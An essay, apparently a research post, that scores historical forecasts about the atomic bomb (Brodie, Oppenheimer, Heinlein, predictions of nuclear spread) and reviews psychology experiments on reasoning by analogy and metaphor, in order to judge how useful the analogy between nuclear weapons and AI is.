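The chance of a lucky hit depends on which stories one counts, though. Berger found that of the many earlier science fiction stories about nuclear energy in a roughly present-day setting, Heinlein's was the only one about weapons. A lucky hit is much less likely if only stories like his count. But Heinlein's story predicted less than it seems to. Panshin points out that its resemblance to real events ends about halfway through, and in *Sympathy for the Devil* he describes a quarrel over the story in 1945, when a publisher wanted to open an anthology with it. Campbell wrote a preface calling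 it prophecy, while the anthology's editor, Groff Conklin, wrote that knowing about fission in 1940 proved only that science fiction writers "read the right science journals".

People have been similarly selective about Wells's later work. *Things to Come*, the 1936 film based on one of his books, begins with conventional aircraft bombing a city, and the war that follows destroys every government above the level of the village. Wells reasoned about bombers much as he had about atomic bombs, but people rarely cite the film as evidence of his foresight about the Second World War.

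A fair test has to select forecasts without regard to how they turned out. Kott and Perconti (2018) tried to do this in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They searched for publications from 1990 to 2000 that described military technology in 2020, and rejected those that were too vague or had no clear date. Five sources remained, including a think-tank report, an army study and a novel by an intelligence officer. From these they took 81 predictions, such as that a robot vehicle would act as a scout.

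Ten senior army scientists then judged the statements, with at least four assigned to each. A forecast counted as true if anyone in a technologically advanced country had fully tested such a system, put it on sale or used it, even experimentally. The judges could give partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, communications, computing and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, and forecasts about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65. Forecasts about weapons that fire at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50.

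Kott and Perconti compare this with three earlier studies, by Fye and colleagues, by Albright, and by Parente and Anderson-Parente:

| Study | Years ahead | What the forecasters had to get right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | The date of an event, within 30 percent of the interval | 14 percent |
| Albright | 33 | Technical advances by 2000 | About 80 percent in computing and communications, under 50 percent elsewhere |
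| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 30 | Whether each of 18 developments in mental health care would happen | 72 percent |
| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 30 | Whether a technology would be ready by 2020 | Average score of 0.76 |

Much of the spread may come from differences in scoring. Suppose someone predicted in 1990 that a weapon would appear in 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success because the weapon was ready by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because they would allow an error of only nine years either way.

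Albright suggested that the 1967 forecasts about computing did well because computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful, and the forecasters could extend the trend. Forecasters in 1940 had no such trend to extend for atomic explosives.

Kott and Perconti did not count the technologies that the forecasters failed to mention, and they regard this as a serious limitation. A forecaster who names ten technologies and gets eight right scores 80 percent, even after missing twelve others of equal importance. Kott and Perconti also left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

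More importantly for the bomb and AI, they scored only forecasts of whether technologies would arrive, leaving out forecasts of their effects on the world. They had good reasons, since a weapon's effects depend on whether there is a war and who is in it. They remark that many of their sources' forecasts about how armies would fight seemed exceptionally prescient, but they did not score them. Most of the forecasters were also professionals, so the study offers little evidence about laypeople. It is good evidence that specialists can often foresee capabilities twenty years ahead, which is roughly the part of forecasting that Wells and Heinlein did worst.

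Fixing a list of predictions in advance and scoring all of them later is the surest way to avoid remembering only the successes. Even people who study forecasting seldom do this. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which Klavans and Boyack named ten areas of science they expected to grow exceptionally fast and promised to score the list once they had data up to 2021. A search in 2026 found no sign of the results.

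## What strategists deduced from the atomic bomb, and what happened

In February 1946, Bernard Brodie and colleagues circulated a draft of *The Absolute Weapon*. In it, Brodie set out eight postulates about the atomic bomb and used them to work out what armed forces should do in a world with the bomb. Readers can now check each postulate separately. Brodie was a naval historian, and he took much of his physics from the Smyth Report, which was already on public sale.

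### Eight postulates

| Postulate | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. One to ten bombs can destroy any city | The bomb's power |
| 2. No adequate defence exists, and a future one is very unlikely | The bomb's power, and how well defences had worked against other weapons |
| 3. The bomb greatly extends the range of existing bombers | The bomb's power and weight, and how far aircraft can fly |
| 4. A stronger air force does not guarantee security | The bomb's power and price |
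| 5. Having more bombs than the enemy does not guarantee an advantage | The bomb's power, and the number of cities worth attacking |
| 6. People should not overrate the danger of smuggled bombs | How a bomb works and how heavy it must be |
| 7. The world has plenty of uranium for bombs | Geology, and how much of the metal is usable |
| 8. Countries besides Britain and Canada will be making bombs in quantity within five to ten years | Production methods, and other countries' scientists and factories |

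Only the first postulate is about capability alone. Postulates 2 to 5 combine the bomb's power with everyday military facts, such as how far a bomber can fly and what a bomb costs. Postulates 6 to 8 depend on physics, geology and engineering, which Brodie had to learn from others.

Brodie's case against defence drew on the V-1s, the flying bombs that Germany launched at London in 1944. On the defenders' best day they shot down 97 of the 101 that approached England, and four reached London. Brodie remarked that if those four had been atomic bombs, the surviving Londoners would not have considered that a good record. Admiral Chester Nimitz had reassured Americans that people had found a defence against every new weapon. Brodie answered that people had been satisfied with defences that only reduced the harm, and that such defences were no longer good enough.

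The postulate about range is less obvious. A bomber that could fly 6,000 miles without stopping had an effective range of under 1,500 miles with ordinary bombs, because it had to carry enough bombs to justify the trip, get home and go out again. A single atomic bomb justified a one-way trip. In November 1945 a B-29 stripped of its combat equipment flew almost 8,200 miles from Guam to Washington, and Brodie concluded that every great power could already reach the cities of every other. He did need to know roughly what a bomb weighed, which was secret. He reasoned that even two to four tons would be a light load for a B-29. (The real bombs weighed about five.)

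Brodie disagreed about air superiority with General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces. Arnold thought only the side that controlled the air could be sure of delivering atomic bombs, since each one cost so much that nearly every one had to hit its target. Brodie disputed the cost, not Arnold's knowledge of air combat. If the $2 billion project had produced 20 bombs, each had cost $100 million, about as much as a battleship. But more than three-quarters of the money had gone into plants that could keep making bombs, and Oppenheimer expected the cost of each new one to fall to around $1 million, less than the price of two B-17 bombers. A country that had 5,000 bombs and needed 500 hits could lose nine out of ten and still get enough hits.

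The fifth postulate follows from the same kind of counting. Brodie argued that if 2,000 bombs are enough to destroy a country's economy, it makes little difference that one side has 2,000 and the other 6,000.

That argument works only if countries can make thousands of bombs, so he needed the postulate about uranium. Rich deposits were rare, and less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235. But uranium is about a thousand times as common as gold, and mining was such a small part of a bomb's cost that a government could afford to dig up poor ore. He was right, and by the mid-1980s the world had around 70,000 nuclear weapons.

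### The general, the historian and the Soviet bomb

General Groves told a public meeting in Washington that a rival bomb was a problem for their grandchildren. He thought the Soviet Union had good scientists but lacked America's engineers and industrial laboratories. Brodie thought this was snobbery. The most valuable secret was that a bomb could work, and the United States had given that away at Hiroshima. The Smyth Report had also described five successful ways of producing the explosive material, so a newcomer could pick one and save more than half the cost. To show an audience how difficult the work had been, a naval officer described a problem that was solved only because one scientist misunderstood another. Brodie replied that the United States could hardly count on foreign scientists not making similar lucky mistakes.

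The Soviet test came three and a half years after Brodie's draft. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), a history of nuclear forecasts for the Brookings Institution, records that an American intelligence report sent out five days before the test still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Brodie, an outsider using published facts, had made a better forecast than Groves, the head of the bomb project, or the intelligence agency with access to secrets. He did have help from specialists. The scientists who had worked on the bomb disagreed with Groves almost unanimously, and Brodie's achievement was to see that they had the better argument.

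He also made two technical mistakes. The first was to think bombs would stay heavy, because a massive casing has to hold the explosive together while it reacts. The United States later built a warhead weighing about 50 pounds. The second was to think an enormous increase in power was unlikely at any point. He calculated that a bomb would have to be some 600 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb to destroy everything within ten miles. Eight years later the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb was more than 700 times as powerful. American physicists had been discussing hydrogen bombs since 1942, but only in secret, so a better grasp of the published physics would probably not have prevented the second mistake.

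Brodie's mistake about power did little damage to his argument, since a bigger bomb makes a nuclear war even less worth fighting. His mistake about weight could have done more damage, because his main conclusion depends on punishing the attacker, and a country that can hide a bomb in a lorry might hope to attack without being identified.

### "A weapon for aggressors"

Brodie (1946) began the second of his two chapters, *Implications for Military Policy*, with the gloomy conclusion that many readers would draw from the first. If an enemy can destroy a country's cities in a day, and neither defences nor larger forces can prevent it, armies and navies seem useless and attacking first seems the only way to be safe.

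Oppenheimer had already written something close to this in November 1945, when he called the bomb "a weapon for aggressors" and said that surprise and terror were "as intrinsic to it as are the fissionable nuclei". He had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, so he understood it well. Brodie accepted everything Oppenheimer said about the bomb's power but reached the opposite conclusion.

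Brodie wrote that Oppenheimer's claim rested on "one vital but unexpressed assumption", that the attacker would not need to fear retaliation. If the victim can hit back, the attacker gains little by destroying the victim's cities a few hours before losing its own. Even the winner of such a war would suffer far more than Germany had just suffered in losing the Second World War.

The disagreement is easier to see as a rough sum. An attack looks worthwhile if:

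gain > *p* × loss

Here *p* is the chance that the victim strikes back, and the loss is the damage the attacker would then suffer. Suppose that, on the same invented scale, a conquest is worth 10 to the attacker and the destruction of its own cities is a loss of 1,000. If *p* is zero, the attack is worthwhile and Oppenheimer is right. If *p* is 5 percent, the expected loss is 50 and the attack is foolish. A more powerful bomb increases that expected loss. The bomb's power therefore supports either conclusion, depending on *p*.

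Brodie saw, without using a formula, that retaliation need not be certain to deter an attack. A good chance of it was enough, or even the belief that there was a good chance: "The prediction is more important than the fact." He therefore advised the United States to first make sure that it could retaliate after a surprise attack. The main purpose of its military had been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

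He wanted the retaliatory force spread over many large reserves, with underground bomb storage, its own communications, and a commander who could act if Washington were destroyed. He also noted that a fleet carrying atomic bombs, hidden somewhere in the ocean, would make an attacker hesitate, though he doubted that such a fleet would be essential. Missile submarines began to fill that role in 1960.

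None of this was wholly new. Frisch and Peierls had recommended a counter-threat in 1940, and Brodie credited several of his ideas to the economist Jacob Viner. In November 1945, Viner suggested that statesmen might become determined to avoid war if everyone recognised that it might bring nuclear strikes (quoted in *Just Like Yesterday?*, Avey's 2023 review of recent books on nuclear strategy).

Brodie and Oppenheimer agreed about the physics, so physics could not settle their dispute. But engineering affects *p*, the chance of retaliation. If a surprise attack can destroy most of the other side's bombs, *p* falls and Oppenheimer's conclusion holds again. That is why Brodie cared so much about burying and scattering the bombs.

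An aggressor needs a reason to attack as well as a safe opportunity. Oppenheimer's assumption held for four years after Nagasaki, when no other country could retaliate with atomic bombs, yet the United States did not drop another one. Brodie attributed this partly to America's obvious weariness of war.

Brodie was sceptical about a more popular way of reducing the danger. Some planners wanted to break up cities or rebuild them as long thin strips, which a few of them estimated would cost $300 billion. He pointed out that if one bomb can destroy a city three miles square, three can destroy the same city rebuilt as a strip nine miles long and one mile wide. An attacker could therefore offset the rebuilding of a whole city by making two more bombs. He also thought that residents would object. The United States never carried out such a plan.

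He was less reliable on whether nuclear powers would fight conventional wars. He found it hard to see how fear of the bomb could be strong enough to stop them using it but too weak to stop them going to war. If war did break out, he thought, the pressure to use the bomb might quickly become unbearable. In *The Revolution that Failed*, Green counts two conventional wars between nuclear-armed states up to 2020. The two usually cited are the Soviet–Chinese border fighting of 1969 and the Indian–Pakistani war of 1999. Neither side used a nuclear weapon in either war, so fear of the bomb can evidently stop states using it without stopping them going to war.

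### World government, and the end of infantry

Many people in 1945 and 1946 thought Brodie's question about military policy was pointless. They argued that independent countries had always gone to war and that the next war would destroy everyone, so the world had to choose between a single government and ruin. Brodie complained that they presented the choice as an "or else", which left no room to ask whether world government was possible.

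In his introduction to the draft, Dunn saw a problem with the milder proposal to abolish the bomb by treaty. If nobody has any bombs, a country that secretly makes a few can dominate the world. The closer the world comes to getting rid of them, the more a country can gain by cheating. He thought other countries' ability to retaliate was the best way to deter cheating, so somebody would have to keep some bombs.

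In March 1946 a board of advisers to the American government proposed that an international authority should control atomic energy. That plan failed, as did the scientists' campaign for world government (Pelopidas, 2011, *The Oracles of Proliferation*). The people who said the choice was between world government and ruin had left out a third possibility, which is what has happened so far: frightened, nuclear-armed governments have gone on quarrelling for eighty years without using the bombs on each other. The predictions may still be right about the long run, but many of the people who made them expected the outcome to be clear soon.

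Robert Heinlein, whose 1941 story had predicted the arms race well, was working as an engineer at a naval aircraft centre in Philadelphia when the war ended. In August 1945, shortly after Hiroshima, he wrote a memo telling his superiors that they were "out of business". *We must ride the lightning*, an essay written for the centenary of his birth, reproduces his list of predictions and recommendations. He expected that there would be no more surface warships, aircraft carriers, tanks or infantry, and that wars might last fifteen minutes. He thought bombs should travel by rocket, and that the Navy should begin by sending a small one to the Moon because this would be good practice and attract fewer objections.

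Almost all of the list was wrong. Five years later, American infantry were fighting in Korea, supported by tanks and by carriers offshore. The memo's conclusion that the bomb made everything weaker useless holds only if countries use the bomb whenever they fight. They came to regard it as too terrible for ordinary use, so they still needed ordinary weapons for the wars they fought. Heinlein himself wrote that the world could not risk another war, which makes it odder that he saw no need for soldiers in smaller ones.

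His prediction about rockets proved more accurate, though they took longer to arrive than he expected. He did not know how heavy the bomb was, and a rocket able to carry one across an ocean would have had to be enormous. Long-range missiles became practical only in the late 1950s, once hydrogen bombs gave designers much more explosive power for the weight. Brodie, who had tried to estimate the bomb's weight, thought rockets with a range of thousands of miles were "still very much in the future".

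Brodie made Heinlein's mistake too. He suspected that the American fleet had become largely redundant just as it reached its peak, because sea power takes time to work and an atomic war would be short. But he added that the fleet would keep all its old jobs in any war without atomic bombs, a possibility that people "must always" take into account. This qualification turned out to matter more than the argument, because every war since 1945 has been fought without atomic bombs.

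### How many countries would have the bomb

Brodie's eighth postulate was about which countries could make bombs. Later forecasters often assumed that the countries that could make them would. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was able to, but Canada could already make them and had not. In 1962 Leonard Beaton and John Maddox published a table of ten countries that might build the bomb. It listed Canada as able to do so from 1957 and described the country's mood as hostile to the idea.

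In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told President Kennedy that at least eight more countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade. A month later Kennedy warned at a press conference that there could be 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s. There were four at the time. By the end of the 1970s there were about seven, counting India, which had tested a device, and Israel, which has never admitted to having nuclear weapons. In 2026 there are nine.

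McNamara had named his eight, so his forecast is easier to score:

| Country | What happened |
|---|---|
| China | Tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Israel | Had a bomb by the late 1960s, by most accounts |
| India | Tested a device in 1974 and declared itself a nuclear power in 1998 |
| South Africa | Built six bombs, then dismantled them |
| Australia, Germany, Japan, Sweden | Never built one |

Only China and Israel got the bomb within the ten years covered by McNamara's forecast, and India got it a year after that period ended. Kennedy's much larger figure did not account for how much each country wanted the bomb, which McNamara's memo had estimated.

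Yusuf found the same pattern over sixty years. Forecasters, especially independent experts rather than intelligence agencies, kept expecting the bomb to spread faster than it did. Every country that eventually got the bomb had been named in some forecast, but the forecasts also named many that never did, and the predicted dates were inaccurate. The Soviet Union got the bomb earlier than predicted, and India tested its device later than American intelligence had expected. Beaton was optimistic in 1962 but changed his mind after the Chinese test. In 1966 he suggested that there might be 32 nuclear states by 1995, when there were actually about eight.

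Yusuf blames much of the early pessimism on forecasters who looked at technology rather than intent. It was useful to know that Sweden could build a bomb, but it was a serious mistake not to consider whether Sweden intended to. The same distinction applies to AI, between what a system can do (its capability) and what it tends to do (its propensity).

Pelopidas counts 28 states that wanted nuclear weapons at some point and gave up, against ten that succeeded. He thinks the word "proliferation" helped to mislead people. It came from biology, where it describes cells multiplying by division, a process that involves no decisions. The word also suggests a chain reaction in which each new nuclear state forces its neighbours to follow. Egypt, however, gave up its nuclear programme when it had better reasons to want the bomb than when it began. It began in the 1950s, when few people knew about Israel's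 programme. By the time it gave up, Israel's programme was better known, Israel had defeated it in a war, and it had no reliable promise of Soviet protection.

Many of the forecasters were counting reactors and engineers, so the metaphor of multiplying cells can't fully explain their errors. But they tended to treat a country that gave up its weapons programme as an exception, when giving up was nearly three times as common as succeeding.

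### Why the arms race continued

From the 1970s onwards, scholars extended Brodie's reasoning into what they called the theory of the nuclear revolution. They considered two countries that each have enough well-protected weapons to destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Neither can win a war, so neither gains anything from an arms race. Allies and distant bases matter less, because they can't change the outcome. A country doesn't need to attack a growing rival before it becomes too strong, because the rival will never be strong enough to win. Crises should become rare, because the side defending what it already has will usually care more and hold out longer.

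The superpowers did not act on this argument. The American stockpile reached about 31,000 weapons in the 1960s and the Soviet one about 40,000 in the 1980s, compared with the 2,000 in Brodie's example. Green describes how Washington spent the second half of the Cold War trying to gain advantages that were impossible according to the theory. It bought missiles accurate enough to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, repeatedly explored defences for its cities, and drew up plans for fighting a long nuclear war. A decade of arms control talks produced little beyond very high limits on weapons, with the possible exception of a treaty restricting missile defences.

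Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made a similar case in a 2020 book, and Avey's review sets out the reasons that they and other sceptics give. One is that a protected arsenal may become vulnerable. Better sensors can find hidden missiles, and more accurate warheads can destroy them, so a government that stops competing may lose its ability to retaliate. They also argue that competition can reassure allies. If the United States had accepted equality with the Soviet Union, few of its allies would have believed that it would risk its own cities for theirs. Finally, countries can disagree about who is defending the existing order, in which case each may expect the other to back down.

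The sceptics accept that nuclear weapons make a major war between nuclear-armed states less likely, but deny that the weapons have stopped those states from competing.

In *The myth of the nuclear revolution*, a review of Lieber and Press's book, Craig and Amadae (2021) defend the theory. They say that the sceptics treat a policy as rational because a government followed it for a long time. But the United States refused to recognise communist China for thirty years and fought for South Vietnam for about a decade, and most people now regard both policies as mistakes. Nuclear weapons programmes also provide jobs, money and influence, so they could have continued without a good strategic reason. Craig and Amadae admit that this explanation is very hard to prove. Green complains that the theory's supporters tended to offer such explanations after the event and seldom tested them.

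Their better reply is that military planners may have prepared to win a nuclear war, but the politicians who would have had to start one did not believe it could be won. In the crises over Berlin and Cuba, the United States made large concessions to avoid war, although it had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. If this superiority had been as useful as the planners thought, the United States would have had good reason to use it in those crises. After Cuba, both sides avoided direct confrontations.

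Much of this dispute comes from treating advice as a forecast. The theory may be right that a thirty-thousandth warhead is useless, but predicting that nobody will build it also requires assuming that governments agree, trust their rivals to agree, and can overrule the people who want to build it. Brodie did not assume this. He wrote in 1946 that countries would not stop at a sufficient number of bombs, because nobody could be sure what that number was and a larger stockpile would bring political prestige. His successors adopted his reasoning about the bomb without his caution about governments.

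### Scoring the deductions

| Prediction | Premise used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Defences will not save cities from a large atomic attack (Brodie) | One bomb that gets through destroys a city | No country has such a defence |
| Other countries will make bombs in quantity by 1951–56 (Brodie) | The main secret is out, and others have the talent | Right about the Soviet Union; France and China first tested in 1960 and 1964 |
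| Bombs will remain heavy, and will not become enormously more powerful (Brodie) | The physics of fission bombs | Wrong on both |
| Fear of retaliation will discourage attacks on nuclear powers (Brodie) | Attackers care about their own cities | No nuclear attack since 1945; a few limited wars |
| The bomb favours aggressors (Oppenheimer) | The attacker need not fear retaliation | No aggressor has used one since, even when it was safe from retaliation in kind |
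| World government or ruin (many) | Independent countries cannot avoid a nuclear war | Neither so far |
| No more infantry, tanks, carriers or surface warships (Heinlein) | Countries will use the bomb whenever they fight | Wrong |
| 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s (Kennedy) | Countries that can build the bomb will do so | About seven |
| Well-protected arsenals will end arms races (nuclear revolution) | Governments will not pay for useless advantages | Wrong |

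Apart from Brodie's technical mistakes, which were about how the weapon would develop, most of the failures in the table came from assumptions about governments that the forecasters left unstated or took for granted. The forecasters who knew the most physics were no better at noticing these assumptions. None of the failures came from misjudging what the bomb would do to a city.

In *Brodie at the Beginning*, the arms control specialist Krepon (2014) similarly concludes that some of Brodie's predictions were wrong, but that nobody was more prescient about the nuclear future. This judgment was made in hindsight, however, and people still read Brodie, like Orwell, partly because he was right. His record shows that an outsider could reason very well about the bomb, but not how well outsiders usually did. The forecasts of how far the bomb would spread, most of them by professionals, are a useful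 corrective.

### Warnings and luck

Kennedy might answer that giving the warning kept it from coming true. McNamara's memo to him was titled "The Diffusion of Nuclear Weapons with and without a Test Ban Agreement", so the government was plainly considering both outcomes. Less than five months after the press conference, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promised not to acquire the bomb, came into force in 1970. The United States also promised to protect allies who might otherwise have built their own bombs.

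A forecast that prevents what it predicts is a self-defeating prophecy, or in Pelopidas's phrase a "self-denying" one. Its accuracy is hard to judge. If a doctor tells a patient he will die unless he stops drinking, and he stops and lives, nobody says the doctor was wrong. But a doctor who gave every patient this warning could claim success with all those who stopped and lived, including any who were never in danger.

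The treaties and American promises of protection probably slowed the spread of the bomb, but Kennedy's number would probably have been too high even without them. Libya and South Africa gave up the bomb although they had no such promise, and Britain and France built it although they had one. American intelligence reports from 1957 and 1960, before either treaty, also judged that several countries able to make the bomb had little wish to.

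Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. In 1957 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have up to 500 long-range missiles by mid-1961, but it had only four. Yusuf argues that such exaggerated estimates gave the American defence establishment a reason to build a much larger arsenal than deterrence required, though he adds that they also encouraged arms control. The Soviet Union could then cite that arsenal as a reason when it enlarged its own.

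Brodie's prediction about retaliation has the same problem, because he was giving advice and influential people saw it. The surviving copy of the February draft has a note on the front asking for its return to General Eisenhower, who was then head of the Army and became president seven years later. If leaders hold back because strategists have persuaded them that an attack would be suicidal, the strategists deserve some credit for the peace. But the peace is then a weaker test of whether Brodie could foresee what governments would have done without that advice.

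It is also unclear whether the bomb kept the peace at all. Green points out that the absence of a major war also fits other explanations, such as the division of the world between two superpowers, American dominance after 1991, and trade. The behaviour of leaders during the Berlin and Cuban crises is better evidence than peace alone, because they had a reason to fight but chose instead to make concessions to escape a particular danger.

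They may also have been lucky. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war had been the same every year since the Soviet test in 1949. The chance of getting through the next 77 years without one would be:

| Chance of war each year | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 93 percent |
| 1 percent | 46 percent |
| 2 percent | 21 percent |
| 5 percent | 2 percent |

The absence of nuclear war so far is good evidence against a risk of 5 percent a year, but weak evidence for choosing between 0.1 percent and 1 percent. Someone who began by thinking those two equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about two to one. Over the next hundred years, the lower figure means about a 10 percent chance of nuclear war and the higher one about 63 percent. Either Brodie's supporters or the people who predicted ruin could therefore still be right, and another decade without nuclear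 war would do very little to settle which.

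## Experiments on how people reason by analogy

We can't tell from history how much the choice of comparison, such as poison gas or battleships, affected what strategists concluded in 1946, because we can't see what the same people would have concluded from a different one. Psychologists can test the effect on a small scale by giving a comparison to some people and withholding it from others. Most have measured whether people solve a puzzle or which policy they prefer. Very few have checked whether an analogy helped anyone predict something correctly, and the best-known study that did was about disputes such as takeovers and pay claims, not new technology.

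### Finding an analogy and using it

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) used a puzzle about a doctor whose patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot remove. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would affect neither. A good solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

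Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but a large force on any one of them would set off mines. The general splits the army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all arrive at once. In an experiment with 142 students, the researchers told those who read a story that it might contain a hint. Of those who read about the fortress, 76 percent thought of using rays from several directions, compared with 8 percent of those who read no story.

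Another group read about a general who has to stage a parade for a dictator. He also sends small groups down every road, but only so that the whole country can see the parade. This story helped 49 percent of its readers find the solution. People can evidently borrow an answer from a very different problem, though they do so more often when the two problems match.

The hint mattered a great deal. In a smaller experiment, 27 people memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones for what they thought was a memory test, then tried the tumour puzzle. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it. Only 3 of the other 15 did, and 2 of those 3 gave incomplete answers and said they had not considered using the stories. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well. When Gick and Holyoak left out the irrelevant stories, 43 percent of people found the solution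 before the hint, and 76 percent had found it by the end.

Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the 1980 experiment and again found that people did better with the hint. Pedone et al. (2001) give round figures for the 1980 experiments and Gick and Holyoak's 1983 follow-up. About 10 percent of people solve the puzzle with no story, about 30 percent solve it after reading one, and roughly another 50 percent solve it once told to use the story. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that in the 1983 study, people who had read two analogous stories did better than people who had read one, both before the hint and overall.

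Anyone who reads an article comparing AI to the bomb has already been given the hint, so they don't have to notice the analogy themselves, which was the main obstacle in these experiments. But the hint only covers the bomb. The same reader may know a good deal about antibiotics or container shipping and never think of them, even though either might be a better guide to a particular question about AI.

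A suggested analogy can also keep people from thinking of other ideas. In the experiment with 142 students, those who read no story offered an average of 2.1 other solutions, while those who read about the fortress offered 1.2. Of the students who read no story, 28 percent suggested protecting the healthy tissue, for instance by making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2 percent of those who read about the fortress. Having fewer ideas did little harm here because the fortress story suggests a good solution, but it could do more harm to someone who learns from the history of the bomb to expect an arms race and then stops asking how else governments might behave.

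People carry over bad ideas too. Gick and Holyoak asked 45 students to invent their own plan for the general before they tried the tumour puzzle. Twenty-four suggested sending small groups down a single road one after another, and 10 of those 24 then suggested spreading the rays out over time. Only 3 of the other 21 did. Spreading out the treatment doesn't help, because the healthy tissue still gets the same dose as the tumour. The students may have known this, since they were told to write down every idea, including ones they later rejected.

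### Irrelevant reminders and matching roles

The fortress and the tumour pose the same kind of problem. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether people also respond to irrelevant resemblances. He gave 42 political science students an invented crisis in which an aggressive country threatens a small neighbour, and asked what the United States should do. Some read a version with small reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in railway boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read a version with reminders of Vietnam, such as refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the American secretary of state during that war. The students who read the Second World War version recommended a more forceful response.

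The name Winston Churchill Hall gave the students no evidence about whether the aggressor in the crisis would stop at one country. Gilovich also asked 14 sportswriters and 18 football coaches to rate invented college players, and they gave higher ratings to players whose descriptions contained an irrelevant comparison with a current professional. So experience did not protect them from the effect, although the samples were small and nobody had anything to lose by judging badly. A picture of a mushroom cloud above an article about AI likewise gives the reader no evidence about AI.

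People who accept a comparison still have to decide what corresponds to what. In January 1991 the United States and its allies went to war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and supporters of the war often compared the Iraqi leader, Saddam Hussein, to Hitler. Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, surveyed students in Los Angeles during the first two days of the war. They asked the students to suppose that the comparison was right and to find the Second World War equivalents of President Bush, the United States, Iraq, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia.

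Of the 122 students who tried, 41 could not find a match for Bush, the United States or both. Spellman and Holyoak concentrated on 42 students whose answers showed a basic knowledge of the earlier war:

| | United States matched with itself in the 1940s | United States matched with Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Bush matched with Roosevelt | 21 | 2 |
| Bush matched with Churchill | 6 | 13 |

In total, 34 of the 42, or 81 percent, kept the leader and his country together. The other answers shifted to fit as well. Among students who offered a match for Saudi Arabia, half of those who had matched the United States with itself chose Britain, while none of those who had already matched the United States with Britain did.

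In a second experiment, 76 students first read one of four short histories of the Second World War. All four were accurate, but two were slanted towards a mixed answer, for example by stressing Churchill's leadership and America's contribution of supplies. Of the 50 students who gave clear answers, 88 percent kept leader and country together. The figure was 86 percent even among those who had read a history slanted towards a mixed answer.

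People therefore work hard to make an analogy consistent, but a consistent analogy can still be a poor guide. The students all matched Saddam to Hitler, yet they reached two incompatible views of Bush, as Churchill or as Roosevelt. Churchill was fighting Hitler long before the United States entered the war under Roosevelt, so the two views suggest different things about what Bush should have done and when. Spellman and Holyoak say it is hardly an exaggeration that the United States went to war over an analogy, but they did not test that claim in their experiments or ask the students to predict anything.

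Two people can agree that AI is like nuclear technology but match the parts of the analogy differently. If one of them matches an AI model with a bomb, the company that trains it corresponds to a weapons laboratory, and a government takeover seems natural. If the other matches the model with a reactor, the company corresponds to an electricity supplier that needs a safety inspector. They can argue for a long time about nationalisation without noticing that they disagree about whether the model is like a bomb or a reactor.

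### Crime as a beast or a virus

A metaphor can suggest an analogy in a single word. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the invented city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The statistics were the same in both versions. When asked what Addison should do, 74 percent of the beast group suggested enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56 percent of the virus group. The rest suggested reforms, such as improving schools or reducing poverty.

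In a second experiment, 253 people recruited online read reports that differed in only one word, and the figures were 71 percent for "beast" and 54 percent for "virus". There was no difference when people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor. In a further experiment, people chose what to investigate rather than what to do, and 40 percent of the "beast" readers chose the police or prisons, compared with 22 percent of the "virus" readers. The effect on this choice disappeared when the metaphor came at the end of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor affects how people interpret what they read next.

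In the first experiment, only 3 percent of the students said the metaphor had influenced their answer, and most pointed to the statistics. A later paper from the same research, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found an effect even among people who could not remember which metaphorical word they had read.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, followed up that later paper and found no such effect. They ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands with 253 people and three in the United States with 259, 252 and 1,026. They added a version that called crime simply a "problem". They asked people to rank five policies and counted how many of each person's top two were about enforcement. In the largest experiment, the average was lowest for the beast version, at 1.05, compared with 1.09 for the virus and 1.10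 for the problem.

Reading about crime did change people's minds, whichever word the report used. In the two experiments where people ranked the policies both before and after reading, the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States. The original experiments could not have detected this, because they had neither a plain version of the report nor a question beforehand.

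Thibodeau and Boroditsky's reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), depended on how one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, was classified. Earlier research had classed these programmes as enforcement. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people rated them 59 on average in 2011, but a new sample of 242 people rated them 37. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted neighbourhood watch as reform, they found an effect of the metaphor in the largest of the four experiments and in a new one of their own with 526 people.

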